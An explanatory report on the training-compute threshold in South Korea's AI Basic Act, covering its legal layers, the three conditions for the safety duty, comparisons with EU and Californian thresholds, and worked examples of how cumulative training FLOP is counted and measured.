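# Training-compute thresholds in South Korea's AI Basic Act and in laws outside the EU and US

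## Training compute as a legal test, and the Korean act in outline

A training-compute threshold is a legal rule that attaches duties to an AI model once its training passes a set number of arithmetic operations. South Korea's AI Basic Act, the country's framework law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 22 January 2026 and sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. A business whose AI reaches that threshold must take safety measures and report on them to the government if two other conditions hold. The European Union has a threshold of 10^25 and California has one of 10^26. Other governments, including Britain's and Canada's, have considered the idea.

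### What the number counts

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training a model means running it on a large amount of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, after each batch. Almost all of that work consists of floating-point operations, and training compute is their total number.

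FLOP/s, by contrast, is a speed, the number of operations a chip or data centre performs each second. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as kilometres relate to kilometres per hour. People mix them up because the plural of FLOP is written "FLOPs" and the speed is often written "FLOPS". Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper for the Stimson Center in Washington, mistakenly gives the Korean threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations per second and adds a footnote that defines the unit as a measure of processor speed. BSA (2025), the software industry's trade association, made the same mistake in its Korean-language comments on the draft rules.

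The legal threshold is a total number of operations, not a rate per second. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives the draft wording as "not less than 10²⁶ floating-point operations". *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), a client note by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim on the act's entry into force, likewise reports that the final text tests the cumulative amount of computation used for training.

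Arithmetic also rules out the per-second reading. A leading AI chip of the Nvidia H100 generation has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a machine that ran at 10^26 FLOP/s would need roughly 100 billion of them. Even a very large cluster of 100,000 such chips reaches only about a millionth of that speed. If the Korean threshold were a speed, the rule would cover nothing that anyone has built. It would also measure the hardware instead of the model. A developer can do the same training job on 100,000 chips in one month or on 10,000 chips in ten months, and the training compute is the same either way.

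Article 32 of the act refers to "the cumulative amount of computation for learning", in the translation set out in Park (2026), *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Developers train large models in stages. They begin with pre-training on a huge body of text and other data, then run further rounds that teach the model to follow instructions or to reason through problems. Cumulative training compute is the sum over all the stages that a rule counts. If pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the later rounds take 2.5 × 10^25, the sum is 1.05 × 10^26, which passes 10^26 even though neither figure does alone. Whether a model reaches a threshold can therefore depend on which stages the rule counts.

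### Two ways to estimate it

Developers and outside analysts estimate the total number of training operations from either the model's design or the machines that trained it.

The estimate from the design, or architecture, is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of one, the unit in which a language model takes in text. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP. Training a model with 5 × 10^11 active parameters (500 billion) on 3.4 × 10^13 tokens (34 trillion) would therefore take 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3.4 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the Korean threshold.

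The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. If the model above had 2 trillion parameters in total but used 500 billion for each token, putting the total into the formula would give about 4 × 10^26, four times the correct figure. Text that the developer runs through the model twice counts twice in the number of tokens. The formula fits some kinds of training better than others. In reinforcement learning, where a model writes out many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, writing the attempts takes computation that the factor of 6 does not cover.

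The hardware estimate starts from the other end:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips deliver in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s each would together perform about 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They would reach 10^26 operations in about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

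An analyst who knows roughly which data centre a company used, and for how long, can make this second estimate without knowing anything about the model's design. Its weak point is utilisation, which outsiders usually have to guess. Over the same 29 days, 30% utilisation would give about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the Korean threshold, while 50% would give about 1.25 × 10^26, which is above it. This uncertainty hardly matters for a model far from the threshold, but when a model is close, only the developer's own records are likely to show whether it exceeds the threshold.

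Lawmakers favor training compute mainly because developers can estimate it before training. A developer has to plan its chips, data and time before a big run, so it can tell in advance whether the model will cross a threshold, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Compute has also tracked cost and capability. The 29-day run above takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, so a threshold at that level would not reach universities and small firms, even without a special exemption for them. Over the past decade, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. How well compute tracks danger is a separate question, and BSA told the Korean government that there was no direct correlation.

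### Where the Korean act came from and what it is for

The act's full title is for a framework law on developing artificial intelligence and laying a basis of trust in it. English sources call it both the AI Basic Act and the AI Framework Act. According to a translator's note in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, "basic act" is the more literal rendering, while "framework act" follows the Korean guidelines for legal translation.

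The government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, according to Park, a law professor at Seoul National University. A first consolidated bill got through a subcommittee in February 2023 but lapsed when that parliament's term ended. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission had objected to it, mainly because of a clause that set a principle of allowing first and regulating later. The next National Assembly merged nineteen bills into one, without that clause, and passed it on 26 December 2024. The chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee had urged members to pass the bill and fix any gaps later by amendment.

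The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the Assembly amended the act on 30 December 2025, with some changes applying from the day the act took effect and the rest from 21 July 2026. The changes dealt with matters such as the national AI strategy committee and the use of AI in the public sector.

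The act promotes the AI industry at least as much as it regulates it. Article 1, in CSET's translation, names national competitiveness as an aim alongside the protection of human rights and dignity. The table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists 46 articles. Of these, 17 make up a chapter on developing AI technology and fostering the industry, with provisions on training data, start-ups and data centres, while six (Articles 31 to 36) set out the duties of AI businesses. Lee reports that lawmakers describe 80 to 90% of the act as promotion. That is an overestimate, since many of the remaining articles deal with institutions, ethics and enforcement, but the duties on business are a small part of the text.

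The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology), or MSIT, is in charge of the act. When the act passed, the summary at the top of MSIT's press release, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024), listed new institutions, support for industry, and trust measures for high-impact and generative AI, but not the compute rule. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reported that, shortly before the act took effect, the ministry cited a principle of minimum necessary regulation and postponed fines and nearly all investigations for at least a year. Park, more critically, says the ministry combined promotion and regulation in one bill to win over different interests, and that its officials have hinted that the regulation was a political concession to get the rest passed.

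### The three tracks

In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes the act as having "three distinct regulatory tracks". These correspond roughly to three kinds of AI.

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video by imitating the patterns in the data it learned from. A business that offers it must tell users beforehand that they are dealing with AI and label the output. The rules are stricter for output that people could mistake for real sound or footage.

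High-impact AI is AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a field the act lists. These fields include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions and the grading of school pupils, and the government can add others by decree. Businesses must check whether their AI is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, they need a risk management plan, a way of explaining results, a plan for protecting users, human oversight, and records of all this. They must also give users the same advance notice as for generative AI.

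High-performance AI is the track with the compute test. Under Article 32, a business must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the ministry. Park links the article to the declarations that governments signed at the AI safety summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and sees some influence from SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed. Sources use different names for AI under Article 32. The law firm Cooley calls it "high-performance", Park calls it "frontier AI", and the US International Trade Administration's export guide, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, calls it "large-scale advanced AI".

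High-impact and high-performance AI are easy to confuse, partly because the English terms sound alike. The act classifies AI as high-impact by its use, while the test for high-performance AI in Article 32 starts from training compute. A small program that scores loan applicants can therefore be high-impact even if its developer trained it on a laptop. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP does not make it high-impact if people use it to draft emails, though the law may impose other requirements on it. BSA confused the two categories in 2025 when it complained that the compute threshold treats heavily trained models as automatically high-impact.

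The tracks can overlap. Shin & Kim give the example of a company that develops its own generative AI and uses it to run a loan-screening service. That company has the duties for both generative AI and high-impact AI, and could also come under Article 32 if the AI was trained with enough compute.

### Four layers of rules

Anyone who opens the act to look for 10^26 will not find it. Article 32 speaks only of a standard that a presidential decree will set, and the detail lies in three further documents. BSA (2026), in comments to the ministry in August of that year, refers to all four layers:

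- The AI Basic Act, passed by the National Assembly, creates the safety duty and makes it depend on cumulative training compute.
- The Enforcement Decree, a presidential decree, supplies the figure of 10^26 and the two further conditions.
- The Safety Notice, a binding ministerial notice that was still a draft in August 2026, sets out how businesses are to carry out the duty.
- The Safety Guideline, a guide from the ministry with no binding force, offers practical advice, including methods for estimating compute.

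The rules contained in each layer have changed over time, so older commentary can be slightly misleading. Chambers reported that the 2025 drafts put the compute figure in Article 23 of the decree, which left further criteria to the minister. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* accordingly described the draft notice as the document that defined which AI systems the duty covered. In the final decree, the provision is Article 24, and it contains the further conditions itself. It is still unclear how the two lowest layers fit together. BSA complained that the 2026 draft of the notice did not explain how it would work alongside the existing guideline.

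## Which AI the Korean safety duty covers

The safety duty in Article 32 covers an AI only if it was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights. Many summaries give only the compute figure, which makes the duty look wider than it is. Cooley, for example, worked from the draft decree and defined high-performance AI by compute alone.

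### The text of the act and the decree

The first paragraph of Article 32 makes the duty depend only on cumulative training compute, the second covers reporting to the minister, and the third leaves the practical details to a ministerial notice. Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree adds the two other conditions.

BSA set out the decree's conditions in Korean in its August 2026 comments. In English they are roughly:

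- the cumulative compute used to train the AI is 10^26 FLOP or more (the compute condition);
- the AI is built and operated by applying state-of-the-art technology (the technology condition);
- the AI carries a risk of causing broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights (the risk condition).

English summaries tend to shorten the last of these. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the English version of the firm's client note, mentions only effects on fundamental rights, as does the International Trade Administration. The shorter wording changes little, because Korean officials count life and health among the fundamental rights. Some summaries also say that compute must exceed 10^26. A model at exactly 10^26 would qualify, but a real training run is unlikely to use exactly that amount.

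None of the act applies to AI used only for national defence or national security, whatever its training compute. The use must be exclusive, so a general-purpose model that both the army and civilians use would not be exempt.

### Whether all three must hold

Article 32 attaches the duty to AI above a compute standard, so a decree made under it can hardly extend the duty to AI below that standard, however advanced or dangerous. The compute condition is therefore required, but the structure of the act does not settle whether an AI above 10^26 must also meet both of the other conditions or just one.

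Some law-firm summaries of the September 2025 drafts treated the technology and risk conditions as alternatives. On that reading, the duty would cover an old model that still posed a serious risk, as well as a harmless model that used the latest methods. If a model must meet both conditions, neither would be covered.

The evidence favors the cumulative reading. In its December 2025 description of the draft Safety Notice, BSA quoted the two conditions and joined them with "and". In August 2026, after the decree was final, BSA said in comments that Article 32 applies to AI that meets all the requirements. BSA's word alone would not be enough, because it represents software companies, which gain from a narrow reading. But Shin & Kim, whose job is to warn clients about duties they might overlook, also join the three conditions with "and" in their account of Article 24. The International Trade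 Administration, writing for American exporters, lists them the same way.

Even careful sources sometimes mention only the compute threshold. Later in the same August document, BSA writes that AI above the 10^26 standard is covered, without mentioning the technology and risk conditions. Leaving them out matters little for a new general-purpose model from a leading developer, which will probably meet both, but it gives the wrong answer for older models and for specialised ones.

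### State-of-the-art technology

The draft Safety Notice of September 2025 stated the technology condition more fully. As BSA quoted it, the AI had to apply the most advanced AI technologies that AI systems currently use. Because of the word "currently", a model that meets the condition this year would no longer meet it in three years if its methods had become routine by then.

The technology condition is probably most useful because it can keep the duty near the frontier without a change to the compute threshold. As chips improve and training methods become more efficient, more developers will be able to afford a run of 10^26 FLOP. With a compute test alone, the duty would spread from a few leading developers to many ordinary ones unless the government kept raising the threshold.

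The condition does this vaguely, however, because it concerns the technology that goes into an AI rather than how well the AI performs. A mediocre model built with the newest methods would still fit the wording, while an excellent one built with older methods and better data might not. The act's definition of "AI technology", in CSET's translation, adds to the vagueness by including hardware as well as software and applications. Read literally, the act might count a model as state of the art because of the chips it runs on.

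The ministry presumably means something closer to "frontier model". But the condition contains no benchmark score, list of techniques or cut-off date, and it does not specify whether the comparison is with models in Korea or worldwide. The scope of the comparison could matter a good deal for a Korean developer whose model leads at home but trails the best American and Chinese ones. In July 2026, six months after the decree took effect, Lee still described the standard for high-performance AI as unclear.

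### Broad and serious risk

The risk condition closely resembles the act's definition of high-impact AI, which also concerns serious effects on life, physical safety and fundamental rights. Unlike that definition, the risk condition is not limited to AI used in listed fields. It also requires the effects to be broad as well as serious, so a serious error in one patient's treatment may not be enough.

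An AI almost certainly does not have to threaten life, physical safety and fundamental rights all at once to be covered, even though the Korean text puts "and" between the last two. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not also have to threaten privacy. The definition of high-impact AI uses the same Korean conjunction, and CSET translates it there as "or". The definition of risk in the draft Safety Notice of August 2026 also refers to harm to life, physical safety *or* fundamental rights.

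BSA points out that "fundamental rights" in Korea's constitution include not only life and safety but also equality, choice of occupation, privacy, expression and property. A chatbot with tens of millions of users could affect several of these at once, for example by leaking personal data or by giving worse advice to one group of people than to another. Because the constitution protects so many interests, little besides the words "broad" and "serious" limits the condition.

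The draft notice helps a little by defining risk as the possibility of harm at any point in an AI's life cycle, together with the severity of that harm. So nobody has to have been hurt already, and a small chance of a catastrophe could count as much as a large chance of something milder. But there is no figure for how many people an effect must reach or how likely it must be. BSA complained about accident reporting that it was unclear whether harm to a person's "body" meant physical injury, and if so how severe. It wanted the reporting rules to name death, serious injury and major property damage. The same uncertainty about "body" affects the risk condition.

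The wording of the safety duty seems unlikely to exempt many large general-purpose models.

 It matters more for specialised ones, whose possible harms depend on what they do.

### Who decides

A business first decides for itself whether its AI is covered. If it wants an official answer on whether the AI is high-impact, it can get one from the Ministry of Science and ICT under Article 33. According to the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release on the November draft, the ministry generally has 30 days to reply and can extend that once by another 30 days.

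High-performance AI has no equivalent confirmation procedure. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles includes one only for high-impact AI. According to Shin & Kim, the domestic representative, a local agent that large foreign AI companies must appoint, can request confirmation for high-impact AI, but for AI under Article 32 it only submits the results of the safety measures.

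A developer unsure whether the duty applies to its AI can consult the Safety Guideline, which the ministry released on the day the act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026) reports that the guideline explains how to determine which AI the duty covers. The ministry's help desk also answers questions about particular cases.

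If the ministry disagrees with a developer and finds or suspects a breach of Article 32, it can use its general investigative powers under Article 40 to demand documents and inspect offices. It would then presumably have to show that all three conditions were met. In the EU, by contrast, the extra duties are presumed to apply to a model above the compute figure, and its provider has to argue that they should not.

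In December 2025, BSA asked for a simple procedure, similar to the EU's, that would let a company submit test results and technical documents to show that its model posed no broad and serious risk. The final decree does not cover models without such a risk, so companies have a legal basis for making that argument, but the decree sets out no procedure for doing so.

A developer that privately concludes that its model is no longer state of the art, or not risky enough for the duty to apply, has no results to send the ministry, which might never learn that the question had come up. Lee reports that South Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's lack of clarity was likely to produce gaps and loopholes. Letting developers assess themselves against two vague conditions seems a good example.

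### How the wording changed

By Shin & Kim's count, five of the nineteen bills that the National Assembly merged in 2024 came from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from members of both. The compute test in the merged text attracted little attention. In their note of 30 December 2024, Shin & Kim described Article 32 as a duty for AI "above a certain scale", but named only high-impact and generative AI when explaining what the act regulates.

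The two further conditions appeared in 2025 and moved between documents before the decree was final.

| Stage | Compute condition | Technology and risk conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Act, December 2024 | Amount left to a decree | None |
| Drafts, September 2025 | 10^26, in Article 23 of the draft decree | In Article 3(2) of the draft Safety Notice |
| Draft decree, November 2025 | 10^26, still in Article 23 | Still left to the notice |
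| Final decree, January 2026 | 10^26, in Article 24 | In Article 24 |

The September draft of the decree followed more than 70 rounds of consultation. According to Chambers, the criteria it left to the minister had to take account of the level of AI technology and the degree of risk. The ministry spelled out the corresponding technology and risk conditions in the draft notice nine days later.

The November draft kept this arrangement. The Ministry of Science and ICT said it would add factors for technology and risk alongside the compute figure. Comments closed on 22 December. The president signed the final version on 21 January 2026, the day before it took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

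Now that the conditions are in the decree, the minister can no longer change them simply by issuing a new notice. The move also changed Article 3(2) of the draft Safety Notice, which contained the technology and risk conditions in 2025 but covers which operations to count in the August 2026 draft.

### Why 10^26

In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it had based the figure on advances in AI technology and on regulatory trends abroad, giving the American standard of 10^26 as an example. An attachment to the ministry's release cited both the EU's figure of 10^25 and the 10^26 in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, so the ministry chose the higher figure knowingly, in keeping with its policy of minimum regulation. It offered no evidence that serious danger begins at around 10^26.

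The American figure the ministry first had in mind was probably not California's. The draft decree already contained 10^26 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed the state's act. Earlier American texts had used the same number, including a 2023 executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The Korean threshold of 10^26 FLOP is ten times the EU's 10^25, though people sometimes say the two match. A slide from Korea AISI (2025), the country's AI Safety Institute, mistakenly puts the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk at 10^26 and gives GPT-4 and Gemini as examples. Outside analysts estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which is above the EU's actual threshold but well below the figure on the slide.

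If a training run at Korea's threshold costs about $140 million, a run at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million on the same assumptions. A model whose training compute fell between the two thresholds would be subject to the EU's presumption but not to the Korean safety duty.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and still sells it in 2029, when its rivals use newer technology. The model still meets the compute condition, because a total of past operations never falls. It probably no longer meets the technology condition. That condition covers how an AI is operated as well as how it was built, and the 2025 draft compared the AI with technology in current use. Both suggest that the test applies to the present, and that the duty lapses as the model ages. One could argue instead that the model still meets the condition because the developer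 built it with the best technology of its day.

This is an awkward result for a safety rule, because if the model could help a criminal write malicious software in 2025, it can still do so in 2029. The risk may be lower by then if its targets have better defences, but the age of the technology is a poor guide to that risk. The duty also has no fixed end date, so the developer has to choose one. If the developer later retrains the model with newer methods, the duty could return.

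A very capable model might need only 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training, perhaps because its developer had better data or trained it on a larger model's outputs. Article 32 would not cover it, even if it were more capable and more dangerous than the ageing model above. The ministry has no power to add an individual model to the list because of its abilities, even if it gets strong test results. Another 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training that counts towards the total would bring it to the threshold, and whoever did that training might then be responsible for the model. Using the model to grade school pupils could make it high-impact AI, but that would bring a different set of duties.

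It is harder to tell whether the duty covers a specialised scientific model. The compute condition is not limited to chatbots or general-purpose models, so a weather or biology model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would meet it, and would probably meet the technology condition too. Whether the duty applies would then depend on risk. A bad storm forecast can lead to deaths, but forecasters compare several models and the danger comes from the storm itself, so the developer of a weather model could reasonably conclude that the duty does not apply.

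A model that designs viruses might have only a few hundred users, all scientists, and still help one of them start an epidemic. The duty should cover such a model if "broad" describes how far the harm could spread, but would not if it describes how many people use the AI. The first reading makes much more sense for a safety rule, and it fits the wording better, since the condition refers to broad effects rather than broad use.

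The last case is a general-purpose model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, meets all three conditions, and is used by a bank to screen loan applicants. The model is high-performance AI, and the loan-screening service is likely to be high-impact AI. Lee notes that such an AI faces two sets of requirements. The developer may have to meet both if it runs the loan service itself, but if the bank runs it, the duties are divided between the developer and the bank.

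The high-impact classification depends on the field of use, the particular features of that field, and how severe and frequent the risks to fundamental rights are. If the bank stopped using the model to screen loans, only the safety duty would still apply.

A business sends the results of its Article 32 work to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but for high-impact AI it must also inform the public. It must publish the main points of its risk management and explanation plans, its measures to protect users, and the name and contact details of the person in charge, and it must keep its records for five years. Some of the work is the same, because both sets of duties require the business to manage risks. The draft decree spared companies from repeating high-impact measures they had already taken under other laws, but the ministry's summary lists no such relief between Article 32 and the high-impact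 rules. DIGITIMES, reporting a Hanyang University professor's account of the act's three criteria, observed that none is very strict alone, but that cases where two or all of them apply could be difficult.

Translation may cause part of the confusion between the categories. The EU's AI Act uses "high-impact capabilities" for the general-purpose models that its compute figure is meant to catch. The Korea AISI slide translates this using *goyeonghyang*, the word the AI Basic Act uses for high-impact AI. A Korean reader can therefore see the same word used for powerful models above a compute threshold in descriptions of EU law and for AI in sensitive uses in Korean law.

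## How Korea counts cumulative training compute

Of the three conditions for the Korean safety duty, only the compute condition sets a numerical threshold. Whether a model reaches it depends on which computation a business must count. Under Article 3(2) of the draft Safety Notice, a business counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but may then exclude computation that did not materially contribute to better performance. Because this rule is broad and its exception is vague, a model near 10^26 FLOP can fall on either side of the threshold depending on how its developer reads them.

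### The wording of Article 3(2)

BSA quoted both parts in its comments of 24 August 2026, when the notice was still a draft. In English, the first part covers "all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning". Preprocessing prepares data for training, such as by removing duplicate pages and filtering out spam. Fine-tuning adapts a model by training it further after it has learned from its main body of data.

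If preprocessing were not expressly mentioned, a developer could argue that it does not count toward the total. The act and the decree refer to computation used for learning, and cleaning data does not train the model.

Ordinary preprocessing adds very little compute. Programs that look for duplicate text mostly compare characters and whole numbers, so they perform few floating-point operations. Filtering 34 trillion tokens with a small AI model of 1 billion parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes about 6.8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. Generating the same amount of text with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly 5% of the threshold. Counting preprocessing therefore matters mainly if the term covers the use of large models to write or rewrite training data.

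The second part lets a business exclude computation that "did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in AI performance". BSA's quotation omits part of this sentence, so the full clause may contain a further condition, such as a duty to keep records.

The exclusion is optional, so a business that wants certainty can count everything and comply with the duty. A business that leaves something out would presumably have to justify this if the ministry asked, because all training-related computation counts by default.

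The Korean word translated here as "materially", *siljiljeogeuro*, is ambiguous, which makes the exclusion harder to apply. It can mean "to a considerable degree", which would let a business leave out a training stage that helped only slightly. But it can also mean "in substance" or "in reality", and the business would then have to count any stage that brought a real improvement, however small.

The exclusion makes sense in principle, because lawmakers use training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do, and operations that had no effect on the model are irrelevant to that estimate. Without the exclusion, a developer that wasted half its chip time would reach the threshold sooner than a more efficient one with an equally capable model.

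### A worked count

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 1 × 10^25 for synthetic data, which is training text written by an AI model. It also used 1 × 10^25 on an earlier pre-training run that failed. The total is 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, and the table shows how it changes depending on what the developer leaves out.

| Computation left out | Total in FLOP | Meets the compute condition? |
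|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Failed run | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.00 × 10^26 | Yes, exactly |
| Failed run, and the 60% of synthetic data that the developer threw away | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Failed run and all synthetic data | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Failed run and reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Everything except pre-training | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |

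The failed run is the easiest to exclude. If the developer deleted the result and started again, nothing from that run is in the finished model. The run can be excluded even if it taught the developer which settings to avoid, because the exclusion refers to an actual improvement in the AI's performance, not in the developer's knowledge. If the developer instead restarted from a copy of the model saved halfway through the failed run, the first half of that run would be part of the finished model and should count.

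The case for excluding the compute used to generate all the synthetic data is weaker. The draft expressly counts preprocessing, which never adjusts a model's parameters, so computation can evidently count even if it only improves the data. The developer would have to show that this particular data did not help. A proper test would require training a second model without the data, using roughly as much compute as the first. In practice, developers compare small models and assume the result carries over to large ones.

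Synthetic text that the developer rejected was still part of the selection process, which is a reason to count the compute used to generate it. A developer that keeps the best of ten answers has to generate all ten, and the nine rejects help make the data good. Excluding only the rejected text could nevertheless bring the developer below the threshold. With the failed run already excluded, the total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the developer needs to remove only a little more than 5 × 10^24. Developers often generate far more text than they keep, and rejecting more than half of the synthetic text would be enough here.

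The same argument can be made about reinforcement learning, where many of a model's attempts at a task fail or teach it nothing. Some training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and if all of them get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Excluding slightly more than a third of the reinforcement learning for this reason would also bring the total below 10^26. Excluding the whole stage would be much harder to defend, because developers use it to make models better at reasoning and other tasks, and the draft already counts fine-tuning.

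It is less clear whether safety training counts. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons may leave its test scores unchanged or slightly lower. The developer could exclude that training if "performance" means ability, but not if it means how well the AI does what its developer wants. The first, narrower meaning has a practical advantage, because a developer just under the threshold could do more safety training without worrying about crossing it.

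The count also depends heavily on how much computation the developer judges at once. Suppose a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, roughly as early studies of large language models found. The last tenth of a training run then lowers the error by only about 0.5%. Judged alone, that tenth looks immaterial, and a developer could use the same reasoning to exclude one slice of a successful run after another. To prevent this, the test has to apply to a whole run or stage.

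On the most natural reading, then, the developer may exclude only the failed run. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so the model meets the compute condition by only 5%.

### When the total is assessed

The Safety Guideline is meant to fill in some of the detail. *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a note by the Seoul law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, says the September 2025 draft covered when a business should assess cumulative training compute, what to count and how to calculate it. The guideline cannot override the notice, and Digital Policy Alert reports that the ministry may revise the guideline as the law and technology change.

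The date of assessment can decide whether a model appears to be covered. In the example above, the synthetic data and pre-training together take 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer excludes the failed run, the model is below the threshold when pre-training ends and reaches 10^26 FLOP two-thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. If the developer counts the failed run, the model reaches the threshold before reinforcement learning begins.

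The wording fits a running total better than a single check. The decree refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and the draft notice includes fine-tuning, which often continues after a model is on sale. A model released at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would reach the threshold after five updates of 2 × 10^24 FLOP each. Its developer would therefore need to recalculate the total after each update, or at least after each large one. A new model trained from scratch would start from zero, even under the same product name.

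The date may also affect when a business must report. Baker Botts reported that the September 2025 draft of the notice gave a business three months "after confirmation" to submit its first results. If that means confirmation that the AI is covered, a business can delay its deadline by delaying its calculation.

The exclusion makes planning a little harder because a developer can judge "actual improvement" only afterwards, once it is clear whether a run failed or a batch of synthetic data was useless. A cautious developer would plan on the full total and subtract any excluded compute later.

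### Three ways to measure

The draft guideline offered three ways to measure compute, which Baker Botts lists as theoretical estimation, empirical or statistical methods, and hardware logs. Developers and analysts already use techniques that fit these names. The techniques differ in the records they need and in how large their errors can be.

A theoretical estimate of pre-training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A model with 500 billion active parameters trained on about 26.7 trillion tokens would need 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the worked example.

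Other stages need different multipliers. Generating synthetic data takes about 2 FLOP per parameter of the generating model per token. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 if the model is trained on every token it generates, 2 for generation and 6 for training. The 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in the example would correspond to about 3.75 trillion tokens. A developer that used a multiplier of 6 for this stage too would get 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a quarter too low.

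For pre-training on short passages, the formula is usually accurate to within several percent. It becomes less accurate as passages get longer because it omits most of the computation for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. In a model of this size with 100 layers, each 20,000 numbers wide, attention adds about 3% to training compute with passages of 8,000 tokens, but about 50% with passages of 128,000. A developer that trains on long documents should therefore calculate attention separately.

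Empirical or statistical estimation could refer to either of two techniques. In the more precise one, a developer measures the operations in a small sample of training steps and multiplies:

training compute ≈ average operations per step × number of steps

If each step takes 8 × 10^19 FLOP and the run has 1 million steps, the result is again 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the steps are alike, the error can be as small as a few percent. If the developer moves to longer passages or larger batches partway through, it has to take new samples, or the average will be wrong for the rest of the run.

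The cruder technique is to estimate a model's training compute from its size, release date or test scores by comparing it with models whose compute is known. The estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. A company that has bought a model and knows little about its training may have no better option. The method can show that a small model is far below 10^26, but it can't reliably show that a model at 9 × 10^25 is below that figure.

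A developer using hardware logs multiplies the number of chips in each job by the running time and the measured speed per chip, so unlike an outsider, it does not have to guess utilisation. At a measured speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, 8 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. The result can still be wrong if the developer records only chip-hours and multiplies them by the manufacturer's peak speed. Nvidia H100-generation chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so choosing the wrong peak speed can double or halve the result.

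The methods can also give different totals even when both are applied correctly. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. If the chips repeat the whole first pass through the model, they perform about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6. Pre-training alone would then be below the threshold in a theoretical estimate (8 × 10^25 FLOP) but above it in a log of the operations actually performed (about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP).

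Article 3(2) can be read to support either figure. The repeated calculations are certainly related to training, and the developer might have been unable to train so large a model without them. But they add nothing to what the model learns, since they only reproduce numbers the chips had already computed, so a business could reasonably exclude them.

The choice of method also affects whether failed runs are counted. Hardware logs cover everything that ran on the chips, so the developer has to subtract whatever it wants to exclude. A theoretical estimate usually starts from the tokens the finished model was trained on, so it leaves out failed runs unless the developer adds them. For a model within 10 or 20% of the threshold, a developer would be wise to use both methods and record the reasons for any difference.

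### Experiments, borrowed abilities and number formats

Whether small experiments count is less obvious than whether the failed run does. Before a large training run, a developer may train hundreds of small models to choose its data mix and settings. Five hundred experiments of 2 × 10^22 FLOP each would add 1 × 10^25 FLOP. None of their parameters end up in the final model, which is a reason to leave them out, but developers run these experiments to improve that model, and they often succeed.

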